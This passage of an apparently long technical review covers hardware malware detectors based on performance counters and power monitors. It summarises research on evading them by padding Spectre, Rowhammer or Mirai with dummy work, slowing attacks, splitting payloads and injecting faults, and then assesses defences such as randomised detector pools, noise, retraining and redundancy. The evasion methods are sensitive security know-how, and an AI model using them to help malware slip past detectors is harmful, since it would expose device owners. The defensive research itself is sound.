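| Standard set | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Standard set | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hard to reduce | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hard to reduce | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

With the standard features, the monotone model was no harder to evade than the ordinary one, as expected from the argument about rates. The better features alone provided nearly all the protection, although attacks designed against them might have succeeded more often. Making the model monotone as well stopped the last few attacks but greatly reduced its accuracy.

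Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *More Is Never Less* that a monotone detector cannot treat anything as evidence that a program is harmless. The toy detector would have to ignore b or count it against the program. To reduce this drawback, they designed a model for file features that keeps the strongest malicious evidence, however much harmless content surrounds it. This would be hard to copy with performance counters, because a counter adds malicious and harmless events together before the detector reads it.

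### Disguising attacks on the processor

Counters work best against attacks on the processor itself. In the 2024 paper *Systematical Evasion from Learning-based Microarchitecture Detection Tools*, Dipta, Tan and Gulmezoglu tested whether such attacks could also evade detection. They rebuilt four published detectors on an Intel machine at Iowa State University and kept only models with accuracy above 90%. Three of the detectors looked for Spectre, an attack that tricks the processor into running instructions ahead of time in a way that leaves traces of secret data in the cache. The fourth looked for Flush+Reload, which infers an encryption key by timing access to shared memory.

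The researchers assumed that the attacker knows which counters the detector reads but not what kind of model it uses. Their software added one kind of extra work or delay to the attack, tested it on the victim's machine rather than against a trained surrogate of the detector, and tried other amounts and kinds until the detector no longer stopped it. Against the Spectre detectors, this took between one and 22 attempts and less than a minute and a half on average. The researchers let the attacker try as often as necessary, which is generous because every failed attempt on a real endpoint would raise an alarm.

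The researchers had trained the detectors on harmless but demanding programs, some of which caused more events than the attacks did. Very high counts could therefore look harmless, so adding events helped the attacks evade detection. A detector trained only on light programs would be harder to evade this way, but it would probably raise more false alarms on a busy computer.

The Flush+Reload detector behaved much like a monotone one. Harmless programs caused fewer cache misses than the attack, so adding misses only made the attack look more suspicious. The researchers got past the detector by attacking only 70 of every 100 encryptions. The attack still recovered the whole secret but took 1.4 times as long. A monotone score protects against malware that adds work to hide, but not against malware that attacks more slowly.

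Dipta and colleagues also measured whether the disguised attacks still worked. One variant of Spectre leaked as much data as before, and the share leaked by the other fell only from 80.6% to 78.8%. The disguised Spectre attacks took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long on average, depending on the detector and variant.

The disguise weakens an attack much more when the attacker has to imitate one particular program. In *Using Power-Anomalies to Counter Evasive Micro-Architectural Attacks in Embedded Systems*, Wei, Aysu and colleagues monitored the power use of an embedded computer running known applications, such as face detection. Their attacker could buy the same device and record its normal power use, but did not tune the disguise to a particular classifier. Spectre leaked data seven times more slowly when it matched the normal pattern. A covert channel, in which two programs secretly exchange data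 through shared hardware, slowed 36-fold. Rowhammer stopped working because it could no longer access memory fast enough to flip a bit.

### Fooling a power monitor

Malware on a chip can't switch off or alter the software of a monitor that measures the chip's power draw from outside, but it still influences what the monitor measures. In *Hiding in Plain Sight?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2022) attacked such monitors on an ARM microcontroller, a small processor typical of industrial and embedded devices. The monitors learned the power trace of one control program and gave each new trace a confidence score for how well it matched normal operation. They were very sensitive. Inserting a few do-nothing instructions into one program lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.87.

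The attacker in this study obtains the same model of microcontroller and a copy of the control program, and uses them to train a substitute monitor. The attacker never queries the real monitor, because a failed attempt would raise an alarm. The attacker must also be able to load a modified program onto the target, for example by first taking over the computer that manages it. This is much more access than ordinary malware has on a PC.

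Han and colleagues split each malicious payload into small pieces and looked for places in the control program where the pieces would disturb the power trace least. They analysed how data moved through the program so that each piece ran early or late enough to take effect. For example, a piece that falsifies a sensor reading has to run before the program uses the reading. This was meant to keep both the malware and the original program working, although they tested it on a development board rather than in a working machine.

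They tried five control programs, taken from applications such as drones and robot arms, and five payloads that did things such as falsify inputs or leak data. Payloads inserted in one piece scored on average between 76% and 90% of the normal confidence score, depending on the payload, while those split up and carefully placed scored about 100%. The payloads were short, at most 119 instructions, so they were much easier to hide than Rowhammer, which has to access memory constantly.

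The results were less clear when the attacker prepared the malware on one device and ran it on another of the same type. Scores fell to about 93% of normal, which the paper calls acceptably high, but it also describes a fall from 0.99 to 0.93, caused by altering a single instruction, as detectable. Whether the malware passes therefore depends on how strict the operator's threshold is. When the substitute monitor used a very different kind of model from the real one, scores fell to between 55% and 82%, so the attacker needs to know roughly what kind of model the real monitor uses. The team tested the method only on power measurements but expects it to work on electromagnetic emission too, since both signals come from the same circuits.

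*Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection* (Zargarzadeh and Islam, 2026) describes a simpler disguise, tested on five Android phones with Mirai, malware that scans the internet for poorly protected devices and takes them over to attack websites. The scanning produces regular peaks in power use, which the researchers disrupted by adding short stretches of harmless calculation. The attacker is assumed to know that a detector monitors power use but to have no access to its model or training data. The detectors took their readings from the phone's own battery gauge, so they were less independent of the phone than an external monitor would be.

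The paper reports that the modified Mirai evaded detection 75.2% of the time on average, although its detailed results for six detectors and four disguises average about 69%. The highest evasion rates, from 83% to 96%, were against a detector that had been only 64% accurate before the attack and probably missed some of the unmodified malware too. The two most accurate detectors, at 95% and 96%, missed 50% to 77% of the disguised runs. Zargarzadeh and Islam say that Mirai kept its core functions, but the extra calculation slowed its scanning, so an infected phone would find new victims more slowly.

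## Randomised and retrained detectors

Most of the disguises described so far depend on the detector staying the same. The attacker adjusts the malware until a surrogate detector classifies it as harmless, and can then reuse the disguise because the same readings always produce the same verdict. A defender can make the verdicts partly random, which makes the detector harder to copy, or train the detector on disguised malware. Researchers have reported good results with both methods, but mostly against attackers who did not know about the defence.

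### Switching between detectors

Khasawneh and colleagues showed how easily malware could evade a single detector, then proposed keeping several and choosing one at random for each stretch of a program's execution. Their largest pool had six detectors, one for each pairing of the three kinds of feature from their evasion experiments with two stretch lengths. Malware may add instructions that hide it from a detector of instruction types, but these may not hide its pattern of memory addresses from the next detector chosen.

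Suppose a piece of disguised malware evades three detectors with probability 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. A device that used only the first would miss it 90% of the time. One random draw lets it through with probability

(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.47.

If every later check is a fresh, independent chance, the malware survives two draws with probability 0.47², or 22%, and three with probability 10%.

Real checks, however, are not independent. Malware that repeats the same loop produces similar readings each time, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, each detector either always or never misses a given program, and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 are the shares of malicious programs that the three detectors miss. Further draws then cannot catch a program that gets past all three. Such programs make up 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 5.4% of the malware if the detectors' misses are unrelated,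 and 20% if every program that evades the third detector also evades the other two.

| Draws | Every check independent | Fixed outcomes, unrelated misses | Fixed outcomes, overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 22% | 27% | 31% |
| 3 | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 6% | 20% |

Correlation between the detectors' misses does not affect the first draw, but it does affect how much later draws help. A designer therefore needs detectors that miss different malware, since adding near-copies to the pool helps little. Repeated checks also give harmless programs more chances to set off a false alarm. Khasawneh and colleagues average the verdicts over several stretches, so single errors matter less.

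### How well an attacker can copy the pool

Random switching also limits the accuracy of a surrogate. The argument comes from learning theory, which studies how much data it takes to learn a rule. If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same readings, an attacker who has found the right features and kind of model can make the surrogate as accurate as they like by collecting more verdicts. Against a random detector, some error remains however many verdicts the attacker collects. If e is the smallest error the surrogate can reach, then

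minᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼΔᵢⱼ ≤ e ≤ 2 maxᵢ eᵢ.

Here pⱼ is the probability of drawing detector j, Δᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which detectors i and j disagree, and eᵢ is the error rate of detector i. To see where the lower limit comes from, suppose the attacker copies detector i perfectly. The copy is still wrong whenever the device draws another detector that disagrees with i. The attacker does best by copying the detector for which this happens least often.

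Khasawneh and colleagues give the example of two detectors with error rates of 20% and 10%, each drawn half the time, and put the surrogate's error between 15% and 40%. The lower limit of 15% assumes that the two never err on the same program, so they disagree on 30% of programs. If the weaker detector makes every mistake the better one does, they disagree on only 10%, and the lower limit falls to 5%. With the pool of six, the team measured a surrogate error of about 25%, compared with less than 1% for a single logistic-regression detector.

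Accurate detectors can't disagree often, so a pool of them is easy to copy. Khasawneh and colleagues therefore recommend a pool of simple, fairly inaccurate detectors over one very accurate model. Because each detector is equally likely to be chosen, the pool's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, and the defender loses the difference between that average and the best detector's accuracy.

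The theory covers copying a detector, which is not quite the same as evading it. An attacker doesn't need to predict which detector will be drawn if the malware's readings look harmless to every detector in the pool. A more varied pool leaves fewer such readings. In the experiments, malware disguised with the help of the inaccurate surrogates no longer escaped detection, and larger pools resisted evasion better. But the team also confirmed that an attacker who knows exactly which detectors are in the pool can evade them one after another, although this requires adding more instructions and slows the program. The team left this attacker out of its threat model, which is a generous assumption for a product that anyone can buy and take apart. It suggested using a changing random subset of a much larger pool as a remedy, but left this for future work.

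Adding three detectors to an open-source x86-compatible processor core increased its area by only 1.72% and its power use by 0.78%.

### Changing the counters

Kuruvila and colleagues applied random switching to performance counters, whereas Khasawneh and colleagues had recorded instructions with a software tool. Kuruvila's group trained several classifiers on different sets of counters and chose among them at random. This suits real processors, which can count only a few events at a time.

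The defence improved accuracy under attack by up to 31.5%. Kuruvila and colleagues swap false positives and false negatives in their formulas, so what they call precision is really recall. Their attack had therefore lowered recall to 54% for the decision tree and 51% for the neural network. This left the defence with less recall to restore than the paper's labels suggest, because the same figures would imply recall of about 30% if they were precision.

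They also calculated that an attacker has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁸⁶⁴ of guessing the whole arrangement of counters and classifiers. The attacker doesn't need to guess it, though, because a disguise that works against most of the classifiers would be enough. The team's strengthened attack still aimed at the original counters, so the experiment shows that a disguise made for one set of counters transfers poorly to others, but not what happens when the attacker aims at all of them. Adding classifiers also lowered accuracy, presumably because the most informative counters were already in use.

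### Arithmetic errors as a defence

Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021), in *Stochastic-HMDs*, kept a single detector and made its arithmetic unreliable by lowering the processor's supply voltage. A processor's circuits need time to settle on a result, and a lower voltage slows them down. If the clock keeps its usual speed, the processor sometimes reads a result too early and gets some of its bits wrong. For a later version of the paper, Islam and colleagues tested an Intel laptop processor and found errors in multiplications but not in additions or subtractions, which use faster circuits. Repeating the same multiplication produced errors in different bits, so an attacker can't predict them.

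A neural network computes its score from many multiplications, and errors in them push the score up or down at random. A program that scores far above the detection threshold usually stays above it, but malware that an attacker has adjusted to score just below the threshold may end up on either side. In principle, a little noise can therefore disrupt evasion without greatly weakening ordinary detection.

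The detector was a neural network trained on the instruction mix of Windows programs, and it was 92.7% accurate without noise. An error rate of 10% cost it about two percentage points of accuracy and hardly changed how quickly it detected malware. At 40% the loss was about ten points, and Islam and colleagues consider anything above 20% impractical. They then had attackers train three kinds of surrogate, using either the detector's own training data or separate data. These are the results at a 10% error rate:

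| Surrogate | Training data | Agreement with detector, without → with noise | Evasion, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Detector's own | 99% → 86% | 84% → 6% |
| Neural network | Separate | 99% → 75.5% | 81% → 4% |
| Logistic regression | Detector's own | 92% → 76% | 72% → 10% |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 92% → 71% | 70.5% → 4% |
| Decision tree | Detector's own | 92% → 70% | 33% → 6% |
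| Decision tree | Separate | 92% → 68% | 31% → 6% |

More noise made the detector even harder to copy, but it also made evasion easier again because the detector became worse at recognising malware in general. At 10% noise, the detector caught more than half of the disguised malware that the strongest switching pool missed.

These evasion rates are suspiciously low. The detector misses about 7% of ordinary malware even without noise, so in five of the six rows the disguised malware was easier to catch than undisguised malware normally is. The surrogates had probably learned the noise, which made them poor predictors of what the detector would miss. An attacker could avoid this by ignoring the detector's verdicts and training a surrogate on correct labels. If that surrogate reached the same 92.7% accuracy, it would agree with the noisy detector on at least 83% of programs, since the two can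 differ only where one of them is wrong. That is closer agreement than five of the six surrogates achieved. An attacker could also run each program many times and keep the most common verdict, which would remove much of the noise. Islam and colleagues tested only attackers who could see the detector's verdicts but not its internals, and they concede in their theoretical analysis that mild noise may make the detector almost no harder to copy.

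The detection results also come from simulated errors. On the real chip, Islam and colleagues could not tell whether the faults were in the arithmetic or the memory, and lowering the voltage too far crashed the whole system. The highest error rate in their 2021 measurements was one multiplication in 100,000, compared with one operation in ten in the simulation. The later version reports higher rates, but at the setting it describes, any single output bit was wrong only a few hundredths of a percent of the time. It is therefore unclear whether a working PC can produce as much noise as the defence needs.

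Undervolting is attractive because it saves about 15% of the power used for detection in the recommended range. In Islam and colleagues' tests, producing the noise with an ordinary random-number routine instead took about four times as long and used nearly six times the energy. But one detection takes only seven microseconds, so even the slower method would finish in under 30 microseconds. For a laptop, that seems a better choice than a voltage that someone has to calibrate for each device and adjust for temperature. The defender would also have to prevent malware from controlling the voltage, since attackers have used undervolting to corrupt computations.

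### Training on disguised attacks

A defender can also collect disguised malware, label it correctly and retrain the detector. Khasawneh and colleagues tried this before turning to random switching. When logistic regression learned to recognise disguised malware, it missed more of the undisguised malware, because a single weighted sum could not separate both groups from harmless software. A neural network learned to recognise disguised malware without missing more of the undisguised malware, even when disguised programs made up a small part of its training data.

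The researchers then copied the retrained network and evaded it again. They repeated the cycle, and after seven generations training failed because the network could no longer separate malware from harmless programs. The cycle also burdened the attacker, who had to add more instructions to the malware each time. Retraining still helps, but only against disguises that the defender has already seen.

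*EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) aims to prepare a detector for disguised attacks before attackers use them. It generates examples automatically with two competing neural networks. One produces lists of 145 counter values meant to resemble a given type of attack, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real recordings. The examples become more realistic as both networks improve, and the team then adds them to the detector's training data. Because the examples are only lists of numbers, nobody can run them as attacks, and there may be no working program that could produce them.

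EVAX detects attacks on the processor, such as Spectre and Rowhammer, not ordinary malware. The team tested it in a processor simulator, using 1.2 million attack samples that came from three automated tools and were not used in training. EVAX had a 98.5% chance of scoring an attack higher than a harmless sample, compared with 79.7% for PerSpectron, an earlier detector of the same type. When the team left whole attacks out of training, EVAX still recognised several of them. For one, it caught 97% of samples, while PerSpectron caught 63%. But three others, MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre, leaked data before EVAX reacted. After the team added them to the training data, EVAX detected each with at least 99% accuracy. Training on generated examples seems to help more with relatives of known attacks than with new kinds.

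The detector raises about four false alarms per million instructions, which on a modern processor means thousands a second. That is too many for an analyst to review, but EVAX responds to each alarm automatically by switching the processor to a slower, safer mode for up to a million instructions. Using one Spectre protection only in this mode cut its slowdown from 27% to 1.26%. With a slowdown that small, the false alarms must either cluster in a few places or be rarer than the paper states, because evenly spread alarms would keep the processor in the safer mode almost all the time. The evasive samples came from general attack-generating tools and from attempts to fool PerSpectron, so they do not show how well EVAX would detect an attack tuned against a copy of it.

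He, Homayoun and Sayadi, in *Beyond Conventional Defenses*, returned to ordinary malware in 2024. They recorded four cache-related counters for more than 3,000 programs on an Intel machine and altered the malware's readings until a logistic-regression model accepted them. As a defence, they used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to train a filter that picks out altered readings. They then added these readings to the training data of several ordinary classifiers. More reinforcement learning chooses which classifier to run, depending on whether speed, memory or accuracy matters most. The improvement in detection comes mainly from the retraining:

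| Classifier | Recall before attack | Recall under attack | Recall after retraining | False-positive rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Decision tree | 79% | 45% | 92% | 9% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 48% | 88% | 26% |
| Simple neural network | 94% | 49% | 97% | 10% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 81% | 5% | 92% | 5% |
| Larger neural network | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

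The larger neural network failed altogether. Under attack it flagged every program, and after retraining it flagged none.

The paper reports a "detection rate of 96.1%" for its best detector, but this appears to be an F1 score. Recall was about 97%. The best single classifier, the simple neural network, reached that recall with a false-positive rate of 10%. If one program in 10,000 were malicious, about one in 1,000 of its alarms would be correct.

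The attack is also odd because He and colleagues edited the recorded counter values instead of modifying any malware. They imagine an attacker doing the same through malicious firmware. An attacker with that much control could probably disable the detector, and would not face the main difficulty of disguising real malware, which is that adding code to a program can't remove events from its counts. The filter recognised every altered reading, but the readings all came from one generator and the attacker was not trying to avoid the filter. The team also did not attack the retrained classifiers again, which was the step that had defeated Khasawneh and colleagues' neural network.

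According to He and colleagues, an earlier retrained detector, described in *HMD-Hardener* by Dhavlle, Shukla and colleagues, improved recall by up to 63.2%. But in 2025 *Obfuscation-Resistant Hardware Malware Detection*, by He, Fernandes and Sayadi, still described counter-based detectors as vulnerable to malware with disguised code. It proposed another defence, a network that learns to reconstruct clean readings from disturbed ones.

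## Faults inside a counter-based detector

The attacks in the last two sections change what a detector reads. Damage to the detector itself can also hide malware, since one broken comparison may make it miss a program that it used to flag. In *Silent Blindness* (October 2026), Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating single faults in counter-based detectors designed to be built directly in silicon, where each comparison has its own small circuit. Most earlier research on faults in machine-learning hardware dealt with neural networks, which keep large numbers of weights in memory.

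The team began with the 144 detectors from its 2024 comparison of classifiers. Half are single classifiers of 18 kinds, with each kind trained on 16, 8, 4 and 2 counters. The other half are ensembles, which combine the verdicts of ten classifiers of one kind and use 4 or 2 counters. Each detector has a circuit description. In simulation, the circuits gave the same verdicts as the trained models on all 7,400 samples, half of them malicious and half harmless, so any change in the verdicts after a fault must come from the fault.

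Two of these detectors, each using four counters, are good examples. One is a decision tree with 115 yes-or-no comparisons, built by J48, a standard tree-learning algorithm. The other is a linear model, which computes a weighted sum. Its name in the paper, SGD, comes from stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train it.

### Stuck decisions and flipped bits

The study uses two fault models. In the first, a comparison, a rule or an ensemble member's vote is stuck and always gives the same answer. A manufacturing defect, an aging transistor or deliberate interference with the chip could cause this. In the second, one bit flips in a stored parameter, such as a tree's threshold or a linear model's weight.

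Suppose a tree checks whether a program has caused more than 50,000 mispredicted branches. That number needs only 16 binary digits, so bit 20 of the stored threshold is 0 (the last digit is bit 0). Flipping it adds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and raises the threshold to 1,098,576. If programs never cause more than 200,000 mispredictions, the answer is always no, as if the comparison were stuck. Some other flips do less damage. Flipping bit 15 lowers the threshold to 17,232, which changes the answer only for programs between the old and new values. Flipping bit 0 raises it to 50,001, which affects only a program with exactly 50,001 mispredictions.

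For each tree threshold, the team tested faults in all 32 bits, plus the two stuck values, for a total of 34 possible faults. J48 has 115 comparisons, so it has 3,910 possible faults.

A linear model's weights are fractions, and the usual 32-bit format for these has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 23 for its digits. Flipping the sign bit makes evidence of malware count as evidence that a program is harmless. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.4 into about 1.4 × 10³⁸, so a single counter decides almost every verdict. Flipping the last digit has no noticeable effect. Here the team tested only selected bits. The SGD detector has 25 possible faults, which is consistent with testing five bits in each of its four weights and its constant.

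### Which faults are dangerous

For each fault, the team ran the damaged detector on the 7,400 samples and compared its recall and false-positive rate with those of the intact detector. It then assigned the fault to the first outcome in this list whose condition it met:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Noisy | The detector gives no valid verdict |
| Evasion | Recall falls by at least 5 percentage points |
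| False-alarm flood | The false-positive rate rises by at least 5 percentage points |
| Silent | Recall and false-positive rate both change by less than 0.1 percentage points |
| Degraded | Anything else |

With 3,700 malicious samples, an evasion fault makes the detector miss at least 185 more than before. A silent fault changes the number of detected malicious samples and the number of false alarms by at most three each.

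The paper calls only evasion faults critical because it assumes that the device passes every flagged program to a software scanner. A false alarm then only takes extra time, while a miss lets malware run. But a large rise in false alarms is also serious. In the earlier example of a million programs, a 5-point rise in the false-alarm rate would add about 50,000 false alarms, and the device's owner might well switch the detector off. The 5-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but trees had a smaller share of critical faults than function-based models at every threshold the team tried between 1 and 10 points.

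### Many comparisons or a few weights

In the J48 tree, 3.9% of the possible faults were critical and 51.5% were silent. The worst fault cut recall from 97.0% to 36.9%. In the SGD detector, 7 of the 25 faults were critical, another 11 caused a flood of false alarms, and none was silent. One bit flip reduced its recall to zero.

The difference follows from how the two models classify programs. A linear model uses every weight to classify every program, whereas a tree sends each program along a single path from the first comparison, called the root, so a faulty comparison affects only the programs that reach it. In a perfectly balanced tree, half of the programs would reach each comparison on the second level, a quarter would reach each one on the third, and so on. Ten levels below the root, a comparison would receive about seven of the 7,400 samples, too few for a fault there to hide 185 pieces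 of malware. Real trees are less regular, but the measurements on J48 and a similar kind of tree show the same pattern. A fault at the root lowered recall by 19.5 points on average and by up to 60, while faults more than ten levels down had almost no effect on average recall.

The pattern also holds across families of detectors. "Function-based" models compute their score with a formula. Most are linear, and one is a small neural network.

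| Family | Detectors | Evasion | False-alarm flood | Silent | Noisy or degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 52 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 70.2% | 21.6% |
| Rule lists and tables | 26 | 5.4% | 3.2% | 65.4% | 26.0% |
| Function-based | 40 | 14.3% | 16.3% | 30.9% | 38.5% |
| Bayesian | 6 | 4.5% | 3.7% | 53.2% | 38.6% |

These are averages over detectors, so a small tree counts as much as an ensemble with thousands of comparisons. They cover the 128 detectors whose tests the team completed, including four nearest-neighbour ensembles that the table above leaves out. The paper's abstract gives 5.3% for trees instead of 5.7% because it averages over 140 detectors, including 12 whose tests ran out of time. The fault models don't apply to any part of the remaining four of the 144 detectors. In all, the team evaluated 453,174 of about 5.6 million possible faults. It tested every possible fault in 101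 of the completed detectors and a random sample in the other 27.

The gap between 5.7% and 14.3% partly reflects the choice of faults. The tests on trees flipped all 32 bits of each threshold, including many low bits that barely change its value, which lowers the share of bits that are critical. The tests on weights left out most of the equivalent bits. If the SGD detector stores its five numbers in 32 bits each, seven critical bits would be only 4.4% of the 160 total, close to J48's 3.9%. Some of the untested exponent bits would surely do damage too, so the true share is probably higher, but the study did not measure it.

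The number of verdicts that depend on each part of the detector explains the difference better than the type of circuit does. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to circuit type, comparators in trees and multipliers in linear models, but their own data suggest that this is not the main cause. A decision stump is a tree with just one comparison, yet with four counters 35.3% of its faults were critical, a larger share than in the SGD detector.

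These percentages matter most if the attacker cannot choose where a fault lands. The study assumes an attacker who can cause a few faults but cannot read the detector's parameters. If every possible fault were equally likely, a random fault in the J48 tree would be critical about one time in 25. In the SGD detector it would be critical more than one time in four, but it would cause a flood of false alarms even more often, which someone might notice. An attacker who could choose the fault would need only the worst one, which for J48 hides most malware.

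Trees are also more accurate before any damage. In the 2024 comparison, the J48 tree classified 93.9% of test samples correctly with four counters and the linear model, SGD, classified 77.4%, so a designer would have little reason to choose SGD.

### Silent faults

The title *Silent Blindness* makes silent faults sound worse than they are. A detector with a silent fault still catches almost exactly as much of the tested malware as before. The faults that blind a detector are critical faults, which by definition lower recall.

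Silent faults still matter, because the totals can stay the same while individual verdicts change. A fault could make a tree miss 50 malicious programs and catch 50 others it used to miss, or make it miss every program in one rare malware family. A silent fault may also do more harm on programs outside the test set. A normal alarm rate therefore does not prove that a detector is undamaged.

On a live device, even a large drop in recall can go unnoticed because nobody knows which of the unflagged programs were malicious. By the paper's calculation, reliably detecting a change of 0.1 points would take more than 70,000 correctly labelled programs. The paper concludes that no check on a detector's output can show whether it has a silent fault.

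A self-test could detect faults much better than a monitor that only watches the alarm rate. The manufacturer could store counter readings from known programs, together with an intact detector's verdicts, and have the device classify the readings again from time to time. An intact circuit always gives the same verdict on the same readings, so a single different verdict would reveal a fault. A critical fault changes the verdict on at least one in twenty malicious samples. A test with 90 randomly chosen malicious samples would therefore miss such a fault at most about 1% of the time (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01). It would also find any silent fault that changes the verdict on a stored reading, but not a temporary fault that begins and ends between two tests.

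### Why fewer counters can make a detector more fragile

Using fewer counters makes a detector smaller and cheaper. According to *Silent Blindness*, a companion study of circuit costs found that four counters gave nearly the same detection performance as 16 at about half the area. But in a linear model, each remaining weight then has more influence on the decision. If all counters contribute equally to a score, losing one of 16 removes about 6% of the evidence, while losing one of two removes half.

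The share of critical faults rose accordingly in three linear models. The paper does not give the counts in brackets, but they match its percentages exactly if the team tested five bits in each weight and in the constant.

| Model | 16 counters | 4 counters | 2 counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 28.0% (7 of 25) | 46.7% (7 of 15) |
| SMO (support vector machine) | 23.5% (20 of 85) | 36.0% (9 of 25) | 33.3% (5 of 15) |
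| Logistic regression | 14.1% (12 of 85) | 24.0% (6 of 25) | 33.3% (5 of 15) |

Reducing the SGD detector from 16 counters to two more than doubled the share of faults that were critical but cut the number of critical faults from 16 to seven. An attacker who is sure to hit some stored bit is therefore more likely to cause a critical fault in the smaller detector. But random defects from wear or manufacturing are less likely to strike the smaller detector, and if each bit is equally likely to fail, they are also less likely to cause a critical fault in it.

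According to the paper, the share of critical faults in trees and rule lists should increase only modestly at four counters. At two counters, accuracy becomes the bigger problem, as it did for the random forest. J48's accuracy fell to 87.9% in the 2024 comparison.

### Why equal votes help

The study tested two kinds of ensemble, bagging and AdaBoost. Bagging trains ten classifiers on different random samples of the training data and gives each an equal vote. AdaBoost trains them one after another, with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones misclassified, and gives the more accurate ones more weight in the vote.

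If ten classifiers have equal votes, a fault in one can change only one vote, so it changes the verdict only when the others are almost evenly divided. With unequal weights, one classifier can affect the verdict much more. Suppose a program counts as malware when classifiers with more than half of the total weight flag it. If a classifier with 40% of the weight and others with a combined 20% flag a program, the total is 60%. If a fault then leaves the first classifier's vote stuck at "harmless", the total falls to 20% and the malware passes. A bit flip in a stored vote weight could also make one classifier outvote all the others.

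The results with four counters agree with this. The table gives the share of critical faults for six of the 13 kinds of classifier that the team finished testing in all three versions.

| Classifier | Single | AdaBoost | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMO | 36.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Decision stump | 35.3% | 21.8% | 0% |
| SGD | 28.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Neural network | 22.6% | 0.09% | 0% |
| J48 | 3.9% | 0.01% | 0% |
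| Hoeffding tree | 2.9% | 4.1% | 0% |

In the 27 completed comparisons, which used two or four counters, Bagging lowered the share of critical faults in 26, while AdaBoost raised it in two. A share of zero means that no tested fault lowered recall by 5 points or more, so smaller losses may remain. The fault models cover the votes and their weights but not the circuit that adds up the votes, where a fault could determine every verdict.

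A detector can resist faults and still detect malware poorly. The worst single fault reduced the neural network's recall to zero, whereas the Bagging version never fell below 63.6%. Since no fault lowered that ensemble's recall by as much as 5 points, its recall without faults must have been under 68.6%, which means it missed nearly a third of the malware. An ensemble of ten also takes up ten times the area. In the 2024 comparison, Bagging raised J48's accuracy with four counters from 93.9% to 95.0% and left SGD's almost unchanged, at 77.4%. The extra circuits are justified mainly in devices that have to keep working despite damage.

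Unequal weights can help if they reflect how reliable each classifier's circuit is. AdaBoost bases its weights on accuracy in training instead. In *Error-Resilient Machine Learning in Near Threshold Voltage via Classifier Ensemble*, Zhang and Shanbhag (2016) simulated low-voltage timing errors, like those in the previous section, in chips that classified breast-tissue samples as benign or malignant. Detection accuracy varied by 16.8% for a support vector machine, which relies on multiplications, but by only 3.2% for a random forest, whose trees use comparisons. Giving less weight to trees with higher error rates reduced the variation to 1.4%. The designer has to measure those error rates in advance, which works for a chip's normal timing errors but not for a fault that an attacker may place anywhere.

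### Protecting the parts that matter

A designer can also keep a single tree and protect its most important comparisons. The usual method is to build three copies of a circuit and take the majority answer, which corrects a fault in any one copy. According to Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues, this requires about 2.3 times the area of the protected part.

Once the simulation has found the worst fault in each comparison, the designer can set a maximum loss of recall from any single fault and protect every comparison whose worst fault would exceed it. For the J48 tree, protecting 16 of the 115 comparisons lowers the predicted worst loss from 60.1 to 3.3 points. Every critical fault must therefore be in those 16. The top four levels of a balanced tree contain about the same number of comparisons. The paper reports an area overhead of 35% for this protection.

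This choice suits defence against an attacker, who would look for the worst fault. Against random defects, average damage matters more, so a comparison with many moderately harmful faults may deserve protection before one with a single severe fault.

Detecting a fault without correcting it may be enough. If two copies of a circuit disagree, there is no way to tell which is right, but the device can stop relying on the detector and scan with software instead. Two copies need about half as much extra area as three, or roughly 16% of the detector's area for the same 16 comparisons.

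The predicted loss of 3.3 points assumes that the protection always works, and the 35% is an estimate rather than a measurement of a finished circuit. Results from other circuits suggest that both are optimistic. *FT-Pilot* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added protection to 14 open-source circuit designs, including a small processor, and tested them with simulated bit flips. On the 11 designs used to compare all the methods, tripling every register (a small storage cell) increased the area by 176% on average and removed all errors. Tripling only the registers that a neural network had predicted to be critical still increased the area by 112%. Replacing some of the copies with error-correcting codes reduced the increase to 71%. Both selective methods left error rates of up to 6.05%, mostly because the neural network had misclassified some registers as safe.

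Protecting the J48 tree should take fewer resources, since only 14% of its comparisons need protection and the simulation checked each of them. But an attacker might disturb two neighbouring copies at once, or the circuit that compares them, and neither study tested these attacks.

### From the simulation to a chip

*Silent Blindness* changed thresholds, weights and decisions in a structural model of each detector, not on a physical chip. The model identifies the damaged part but omits the individual logic gates and the circuits that deliver the counter readings and control the timing. The team expects a gate-level simulation to rank the families in the same order but has not run one.

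In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) simulated more than two million faults for each of three neural networks on a commercial neural processing unit, a processor block built to run such networks. The parts that directed the flow of data and decoded the weights were generally more sensitive than the rest. Every part looked more reliable when the team ignored faults in the logic gates between storage cells. Protecting only some parts was enough to meet the strictest car-safety standard for random errors. The team duplicated two parts and used sturdier storage cells in two others, which added 38% to the area, compared with 100% for duplicating everything.

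The test data and the choice of faults also limit the results. The 7,400 samples include the 70% that the team used for training, so J48's starting recall of 97.0% is probably higher than it would be on new programs. The nearest-neighbour detectors classify a program by comparing it with stored training samples. The team did not inject faults into those samples, although they take up more memory than anything else in the 144 designs.

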